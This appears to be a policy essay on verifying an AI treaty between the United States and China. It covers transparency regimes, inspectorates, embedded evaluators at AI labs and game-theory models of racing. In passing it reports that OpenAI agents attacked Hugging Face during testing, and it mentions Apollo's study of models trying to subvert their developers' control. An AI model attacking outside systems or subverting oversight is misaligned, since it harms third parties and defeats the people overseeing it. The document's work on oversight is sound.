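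Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because those limits would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how better design can help. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. In the example's terms, this reduced *s* while keeping *p* high enough.

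These cases show that the tradeoff is real, but not how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure covers races in which the tradeoff came up, and some of them might have gone ahead without it. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also use secrecy as a respectable excuse.

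### The same tradeoff in an AI agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, War on the Rocks, August 2026) applies the theory to a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but they could still train whatever they wanted.

Daley borrows a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. A missile silo is large, immobile and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may sit in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. An AI data center resembles both. It is big and needs a lot of power, which makes it easy to monitor, but the same machines may serve customers, do scientific research and analyze intelligence.

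To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. So *s* may be high even for a simple compute limit.

Technical progress doesn't necessarily help, because AI that can detect a forbidden run from less evidence can also extract more secrets from records that looked harmless, including records a rival stored years earlier. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears this withholds data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make the first state more afraid.

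A similar problem arose in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismology couldn't settle the number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

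Daley's main proposal is "filterability". The parties should design each channel so that it reveals whether a state is complying without revealing its other secrets, and so that the inspected state can check what information left the building. The neutral data center is an attempt at this. An article in Lawfare argues that such methods would let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up their secrets. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data.

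Daley is more guarded, noting that researchers have measured and reduced the leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether a whole system would hold up against a hostile state. Coe and Vaynman argue that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the tradeoff, but only if each side believes the other hasn't infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

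For a compute cap, the optimists have a good case. The parties agree beforehand on a single yes-or-no question. If the equipment works, *p* can be high while *s* stays close to zero.

Revising the limits is a different problem, because someone has to decide in advance what a filter should let through. The sensor at the missile factory worked because the two governments had already decided which missile to ban. In the continual-learning case, nobody had anticipated the question. The Americans could judge whether the Chinese discovery was dangerous only by learning roughly how it worked, which would teach them enough to start copying it. Inspectors at a missile factory can see the evidence without seeing the secrets, but with a research result the two are usually the same.

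A partial filter might still be useful. An AI system that read a lab's code could report that the lab had a new training method without describing it. The other government could then ask to negotiate, but it would have to bargain without knowing what it was asking the lab to give up, and the lab's government would have a strong incentive to say the method was harmless.

### Three ways to open the labs

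The AI Futures Project considered three regimes for a world in which frontier research continues. Under all three, each government can see how the other uses its chips, the model weights stay secure, and the public can use frontier models. The regimes differ in how much of the research gets out.

Plan A recommends total research transparency, under which frontier research takes place in special data centers that keep two internal databases. A closed one holds the model weights, some of the training data and some of the settings, and no human may look inside it. An open one holds everything else, including the code and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can ask for material from the open database, and whatever leaves goes into a public record. The total outflow is capped at about one megabyte a second, which is enough for code and reports but makes it harder to get the weights out. People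 bid for a share of that capacity.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and the computers sit inside a guarded boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors. Finished models can leave for the data centers that serve customers. Reports can leave once both sides have approved them and made any necessary redactions. The researchers can also leave, and they take what they remember with them.

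Algorithmic security closes that last gap. Researchers and auditors live on site and can't go home or send information out. Model weights still go to the data centers that serve customers, but the outside world learns nothing else about the research except through an occasional signal, each a single yes or no.

The AI Futures Project has roughly estimated what each option would reveal. The first column below estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, meaning AI development that a party hides in breach of the deal. The second, from one co-author, estimates how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world.

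| Regime | Algorithmic progress leaked | Safety-relevant information made public |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0% |

These figures are based on judgment rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project calls the leak figures very rough, says its team are not security experts, and would like people who are to make their own forecasts. The public-information figures weight each piece of information by how much it matters for decisions about safety, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

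By these estimates, total transparency would leak only two-thirds of algorithmic progress, because some of the progress lies in large datasets that stay in the closed database. Filtered transparency would leak nearly half, because a good idea in AI is often short enough to memorize. The co-author also estimates the leakage of progress as a whole, assuming that half comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a thief could capture only by stealing the weights. If 10% of the weights leaked under total transparency, the overall figure would be about 38%. The corresponding estimates are 24% for filtered transparency and 7% for algorithmic security.

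On these numbers, moving from total to filtered transparency reduces algorithmic leakage by 20 points and public information by 50. Moving from there to algorithmic security reduces leakage by another 33 points and public information by another 40. If a point of leakage matters about as much as a point of public information, filtered transparency looks like a poor compromise. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Someone who worries more about covert projects could accept every number in the table and choose algorithmic security.

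The second column also measures what the public learns, whereas the premise is about what governments can see. Under filtered transparency, each government has auditors who watch the research directly, so it might learn enough to ask for a ban even if the public learns little. This could fail because both sides must approve the reports. In the continual-learning case, China could have asked to redact the results that alarmed the Americans. The auditors would know about them, but might not be free to tell the regulators who had to decide.

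Algorithmic security would let states enforce a limit but not revise it. An American president could hardly ask Xi Jinping to ban a technique based only on a single "no". In practice, the auditors inside would have to decide what to allow, making them something like the secretive global regulator that Plan A was designed to avoid.

Total transparency deals with Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff by giving up the secret. If everyone receives a new algorithm at the same time, inspectors gain no private advantage from seeing it. The US would lose much of its lead, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea. China has less to lose in algorithms and possibly more in other secrets, since Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are more damaging to a closed state than to an open one. Both countries could reduce that second kind of loss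 by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues suggest, so that a visitor to one doesn't learn about the other.

The regimes also differ in how quickly information arrives. Under total transparency, almost all new algorithms become public immediately. Under filtered transparency, officials from two rival governments must first agree on the wording of each report. If that took six months, the best models' time horizon would have roughly tripled, at the rate METR measured, by the time outsiders read the report. States may want some delay, because older information is less useful to a rival. Harack and colleagues list the length of the delay among the things governments would have to negotiate.

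## Standing inspectorates

The length of the delay also depends on who collects the information. Under total transparency anyone can look, but under a narrower arrangement somebody has to go into the labs and report back. States could send inspectors for one visit at a time or set up a standing inspectorate, a permanent body with continuing rights of access.

### What a permanent body adds

Treaties use three main kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site, usually on a schedule, and check it against the state's declaration. In a continuous inspection, people or instruments stay at the site. A challenge inspection happens at short notice because someone suspects a violation, and it can cover places the state never declared.

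Scheduled visits work well for monitoring things that change slowly, but a training run can finish quickly. After the parties had spent two years lowering the cap to keep up with better algorithms, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed it in about eight days. The whole run could fit between two monthly visits, and the inspectors would then depend on the data center's own records. Resident inspectors might notice the run while it could still be stopped.

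A gap in the record is also hard to repair. In 2022 Iran removed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was using to watch its nuclear program. New cameras could not have shown what happened in the missing months, and the agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

Inspectors who stay at a lab also learn what is normal there. Suppose a tenth of the lab's chips are running a job called "adapter refresh". A visitor has to accept the lab's explanation of the job, but an inspector who has been there for a year knows that it didn't exist last month and can ask who started it. An inspectorate is most likely to learn about work that no rule yet covers by noticing and asking about changes like this.

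Visits timed to a model's release would come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for hidden misbehavior, adds that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, often long before it releases them.

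Stationing inspectors permanently also has drawbacks. Resident inspectors learn more of the secrets that states fear inspection will expose, and they may hesitate to accuse people they have worked alongside for years.

### Votkinsk, The Hague and Vienna

Rival states can inspect each other directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart at the gate. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the Votkinsk inspections with later arrangements and note that Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah.

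The symmetry helped protect the inspectors, since a government that expelled the other side's team would have lost its own team in the other country. An American team in a Chinese lab and a Chinese team in an American one would have the same protection. But the Americans at Votkinsk could do their job from the gate, because a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it. A lab can use a new training method without moving anything out of the building, so inspectors working for the rival government would have to be inside, where they would learn far more.

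A treaty can instead create its own inspection body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs about 100 inspectors to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. They routinely visit declared sites, including private chemical plants. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within twelve hours. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and papers, as long as it finds another way to address the suspicion.

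This is a strong power on paper, but no state used it in the convention's first quarter-century. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request such inspections when a great power backs the violator. In an AI agreement, the most likely suspects would be the great powers themselves. The researchers therefore suggest that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

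Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. If the parties checked 1,000 sites every week, and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, they would face about 52 groundless inspections a year. Inspectors might start with a phone call or a look at the site's records, and travel only if that didn't explain the alarm.

The last option is to give wider powers to an agency that already exists. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq passed these checks, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a large undeclared enrichment program, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly.

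In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. They check that a state's declaration is correct and also look for signs that it is incomplete.

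The IAEA's Additional Protocol is the closest precedent for moving from verification to shared visibility, but it came late. The IAEA adopted it six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each state could still decide whether to accept it. If the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would double twenty times in six years. An AI inspectorate therefore needs wider powers from the start.

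### The Uppsala count

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted how often negotiators have chosen each arrangement. They worked at a research sprint in April 2026, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It gave them 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements, dated between 1959 and 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, give the number of agreements as 33.)

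In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they do so under 53%, while a body created by the treaty inspects under 26% and an existing outside body under 21%. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements. A deal between the United States and China would be bilateral, so most of its precedents use mutual inspection, as at Votkinsk.

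International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. That may be right, but challenge inspections are also concentrated in multilateral treaties, as are most of the institutions. Negotiators may have chosen an institution because the treaty had many members, and given it the power to conduct challenge inspections for some other reason.

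A count of designs can't show which ones work. The database would count the OPCW's unused power to make challenge inspections the same way as a power that inspectors used every month. It doesn't measure how much cheating was caught or deterred. It also leaves out agreements that states never reached, such as the complete ban on nuclear tests that negotiators failed to agree on in 1963. If mutual inspection often wrecks negotiations, a list of signed treaties will make it look better than it is.

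Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight, in which governments inspect labs, and would meanwhile prepare for an international body. For a multilateral treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring and uses visits to follow up anomalies. In the database, international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other do. For AI, remote monitoring would suit chips and electricity better than research.

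### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The closest equivalent to a resident AI inspector is an embedded evaluator, who belongs to an outside organization but works inside an AI company. These arrangements are only a few months old. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up.

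In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

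Anthropic can still make redactions, which according to EconoTimes must fall within predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls within them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR described a broader right that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

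Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under the old terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. When METR later had deeper access, it learned more but also had to leave out more.

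The access affected METR's conclusions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after seeing extensive non-public data, it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An inspectorate would exist largely to make findings like this, though a foreign government would want to see the evidence before making concessions based on them.

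OpenAI's program is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

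The other two have published more of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of OpenAI's own alignment tests and states that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

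| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Four set questions about subversion | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
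| Can the evaluators say that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

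Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits where METR's staff work better than it fits their powers. A bank can't ask its examiner to leave, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks, since it shares a research center with some employees of AI labs. Donations fund METR, but the companies give it access to their models and credits to run them. An agreement between states could give inspectors legal rights that a lab couldn't withdraw, though a government still could.

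### A specification for an AI inspectorate

These precedents suggest what an inspectorate would need under an adjustable agreement.

An inspectorate covering ten frontier labs in the United States and China, with a team of twelve at each lab, six from each country, would need 120 inspectors, slightly more than the OPCW has. Pay would make them harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

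Paying the 120 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $60 million a year, roughly the 2025 price of 1,900 H100s. Governments could easily afford this, but they would have to be willing to pay inspectors several times what they pay ministers. They should also not copy the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which drives out experienced people. Every departing inspector would know things that a competitor would pay for, so contracts would need to require a long break before an inspector could join a lab.

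**Access.** Inspectors should be able to read code, training logs and internal messages, and to talk to any employee without the company's permission. They should not have to connect each question to a rule. In an exercise described in Cotra's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify its questions in advance, so it had no way to discover a problem it hadn't already imagined. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also covered just one month.

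Resident teams can't find a secret lab, so the inspectorate would also need challenge inspections. With only two main parties, requiring majority approval for each inspection would let the suspected party block it. The INF Treaty avoided this by allowing each side a fixed number of short-notice visits to listed sites, twenty a year at first, without anyone's approval. An AI agreement could set a similar quota and extend it to unlisted sites.

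**Confidentiality.** METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, and they use a codename. An inspectorate would need similar rules and good computer security. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and later probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that held the secrets of every American and Chinese lab would attract far more capable attackers.

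Secrecy can also stop inspectors from thinking properly. During METR's first embedded exercise, only one employee knew what was going on and had to hide it from a manager in meetings for three weeks. It would be better to keep each lab's secrets within the team inspecting it and one central group of analysts, who could speak freely to one another. Otherwise nobody would notice if, say, three labs started using the same new method.

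The inspectorate needs the right to report developments to governments even when they break no rule. It could send a short notice that answers a fixed set of questions: what the new systems can do, whether existing safety tests still work on them, how hard the work would be to reproduce, and how soon it might spread. The lab's government could have, say, two weeks to remove technical details, but could not withhold the notice or change its conclusions.

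In Plan A's continual-learning story, the Americans would learn from such a notice that a Chinese lab had early results with models that keep learning after release, so testing models only before release would no longer be enough. The Americans could probably ask for talks on that basis. The notice wouldn't reveal the training method, although knowing that an approach works also helps a competitor. The Chinese government would at least know exactly what the notice had revealed, but the American inspectors in the building would know more than that. The weakest part of the design is that the confidentiality rule would have to stop those inspectors from telling their own government the rest.

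The public should also get a version. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a friendly inspector from a rigorous one. When publication is impossible, a sensible minimum is the right to say what was redacted and how much it mattered, as METR has with Anthropic.

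**Facts or recommendations.** Cotra thinks evaluators should investigate open questions and produce evidence instead of concentrating on verifying companies' claims, because the science of AI risk is too young and most of the claims are too vague to verify. This is a good reason for an inspectorate to begin by reporting facts rather than recommending limits, and there is also a political one. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could at first establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Member states voted in 2018 to let the organization name the culprits, and Russia, Syria's ally, fought the change. Inspectors who recommend limits would make similar enemies, and a government that expected to lose an argument could start by attacking the inspectors.

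But governments can't do much with raw facts about training methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A reasonable division of work is for the inspectorate to estimate the effects of a proposed limit, such as how many of last year's training runs a lower cap would have stopped, and for a separate panel of scientists to recommend a limit, with the decision still left to the parties.

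### The inspectors in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written much of this into a draft treaty, though for a different purpose. The draft aims to halt progress toward superintelligence, so its inspectors would mainly look for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of banned research.

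A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives these jobs to an agency called the ISIA. Under *Article IX*, one of its divisions can interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs. Another division collects tips and intelligence. *Article X* requires member states to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and void any contract that would silence them. These protections are nearly the opposite of OpenAI's rules for Apollo. The specification above should include them, since an employee who is free to talk may be the cheapest source of warning about a new practice.

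Under the draft's rules for challenge inspections, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles. Both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year unless the executive council changes the limit.

However, a majority of the council has to approve each inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, so both would have to agree, and either could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would work better because it takes a large majority to stop an inspection, and on a council of two the suspected country could not supply that alone. Giving each side a quota of inspections that need no vote would also solve the problem.

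*Article X* also requires inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. This protection is reasonable during a halt, when almost any new way to train a frontier model is already forbidden and therefore pertinent. Under an adjustable agreement, the same rule could prevent an inspector from mentioning a new practice such as continual learning, so the treaty would have to explicitly require inspectors to report new practices.

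## Whether seeing a rival's progress encourages restraint or racing

Plan A's third premise is that a government that sees a rival's breakthrough will prefer a joint ban to copying it. Some game theory supports this, because a state has less reason to cheat if it expects to be caught quickly. But in other models, rivals cut corners on safety to win when they can see that they are nearly level.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

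The case for restraint is easiest to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states have agreed on a limit, say the 10²⁶ cap, and every month each state either complies or secretly exceeds it. While both comply, each receives a payoff of *R* a month. A state that cheats while the other complies receives *T*, which is more than *R*. Once the other state finds out, the deal ends and both race from then on, each receiving *P*, which is less than *R*.

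Let *L* be the number of months it takes to detect cheating. States also care less about later payoffs, so a payoff one month away is worth only a fraction *δ* of the same payoff today. Complying forever is then worth

*R* / (1 − *δ*)

and cheating is worth *T* for *L* months and *P* after that:

[*T* × (1 − *δ*^*L*) + *P* × *δ*^*L*] / (1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if *R* ≥ *T* × (1 − *δ*^*L*) + *P* × *δ*^*L*, which rearranges to

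*δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The left side shrinks as detection gets slower. The right side grows as cheating becomes more tempting.

Suppose *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9. The right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the deal survives a delay of six months but not seven. The exact limit is about six and a half months, but it moves a lot when the numbers change:

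| Change to the example | Longest delay the deal survives |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 months |
| Secret cheating pays 9 instead of 5 | 2.7 months |
| Racing pays −5 instead of 1 | 15 months |
| *δ* = 0.8 | 3.1 months |
| *δ* = 0.99 | 69 months |

The discount factor *δ* reflects both a government's impatience and the chance that the deal will end for some unrelated reason, such as an election or a crisis over Taiwan. At 0.9 a month, a payoff a year away is worth only 28% of its value today. That seems very low for impatience alone, but a state that sees a one-in-ten chance of collapse every month has little reason to protect next year's benefits. A deal that both sides expect to last can therefore survive slower detection, and fear of the race also helps it survive.

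Total research transparency would make *L* very short in known labs, where Cotra thinks checking compliance would become almost trivial. But a state that wanted to cheat would do it where detection is slowest, probably in a covert project, so the delay there is the one that matters in the formula.

### When a lead becomes irreversible

The formula also needs the honest state to be able to race on equal terms once it discovers the cheating. With AI, it may be too late for that. Suppose four months of secret work give the cheater a lead that nobody can close, perhaps because its AI systems are now speeding up their own development. From then on it receives *W* a month, whatever the other side does. If detection takes longer than four months, cheating gives an average payoff, weighted by the discount factor, of

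*T* × (1 − *δ*⁴) + *W* × *δ*⁴.

If *W* is 10, cheating is worth about 8.3, compared with 3 for complying. The deal therefore fails, although a five-month delay would have been acceptable under the original formula. Raising *δ* to 0.99 increases the value of cheating to 9.8, because a more patient state cares more about a permanent advantage. As long as *W* is at least *R*, no discount factor makes the deal hold.

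The cheater doesn't need to be sure of success. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a permanent lead by the time the other side finds out, and otherwise they race as before. Its expected payoff after detection is then 1.9 a month instead of 1, and the longest safe delay falls from 6.6 months to 4.2. With a 20% chance, it falls to less than one month. Above about 22%, no delay is short enough. (In practice, faster detection would also lower the chance of a permanent lead, so it would help twice.)

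The deadline for inspectors is therefore the shorter of the delay from the formula and the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive lead. Nobody knows how long a cheater would need, and that time probably shrinks as AI takes over more of AI research. The parties can lengthen it by keeping the limit well below dangerous capabilities, so that a cheater has further to go. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centers has the same purpose, since destroying them would let the honest state reverse a lead it could never close by racing.

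### A race that can end in disaster

The prisoner's dilemma represents racing only as a low payoff, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explicitly models the risk of disaster that gives firms a reason to slow down. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms care only about profit, and they would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

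In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, after a fixed lag. Whether the firms can "pace", meaning advance only as fast as safety research does, depends on the lag and the size of the risk.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a year at top speed multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.2 and cuts its rival's by a third, safety research moves at half the top speed, and firms value a dollar next year at 61 cents today. The risk of disaster is constant while the leader is above the safe level. The model then gives these results:

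| Yearly chance of disaster above the safe level | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 14% | They cannot pace at any lag |
| 20% | 4 months |
| 22% | 11 months |
| 26% | 2 years |
| 30% | Nearly 4 years |
| 33% or more | Any lag |

Visibility matters only for the middle values in the table. At 14%, the firms would rather race even if each could see everything the other did. At 33%, each firm would hold back even without watching its rival, because going faster would put its own profits at too much risk. In between, faster disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still each firm's best response if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the disclosure lag.

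Here, a firm that races in secret gains a lead it never loses. Pacing can survive even if the rival takes months or years to find out, because the rival remains in business and can race in response, which puts both firms' profits at risk. A permanent lead is therefore less of a problem for an agreement than a decisive lead, which would leave the rival unable to respond.

The model probably makes secrecy look safer than it is. In the model, hidden systems can't cause a disaster until a firm deploys them, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Fudenberg and Koh write mainly about firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

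*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, gives a less encouraging result. In this model, a firm that stops can never restart, and neither firm is sure that its rival is rational enough to stop in return. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, better monitoring can at first make things worse. Two firms that would both have stopped immediately may each decide to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because that proof will now arrive soon. Stopping early works again only when detection becomes very fast.

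In a summary of the paper in *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) explains that faster news has a clearer benefit when one firm goes first, because a rational rival can respond sooner. This gives governments some reason to worry about incomplete monitoring at the start of a deal, when each side could use it as an excuse to wait for the other to stop first.

### How knowing more can raise the danger

The best-known argument against visibility is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

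Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team receives 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels once, each choosing the best response to the others' choices.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's skill, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. With two teams, the safety levels work out as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

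- If nobody knows anything, both teams choose *μ* / 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own skill *x*, it chooses *x* / (1 + *e*).
- If all skills are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader chooses *Δ* / *e*.

Suppose *μ* is 2, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and the teams have skills of 1.9 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own skill, the leader knows it is near the top of the range and chooses a safety level of 0.95, so the chance of disaster is 5%. If skills are public, the leader sees a rival just 0.2 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. But if the second team's skill were 0.3, making skills public would lower the risk from 5% to zero, because the leader would see that it could take every precaution and still stay ahead.

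Averaging over all possible skills gives the overall risk for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own skill | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing nothing is always safest, but real labs know a fair amount about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. Public information is more dangerous than private information in three of these rows and safer in the other two, where enmity is lower and skill matters less. The popular summary of the result, that information makes races more dangerous, omits those two cases.

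Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax one of the strongest assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins. Two states again trade safety against performance, but luck matters too. The chance that the state with the better performance wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

They call *m* the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* increases, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

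Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, and harder if they discover they are close. In the paper's main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. If cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, it has little reason to do so even when a rival is close.

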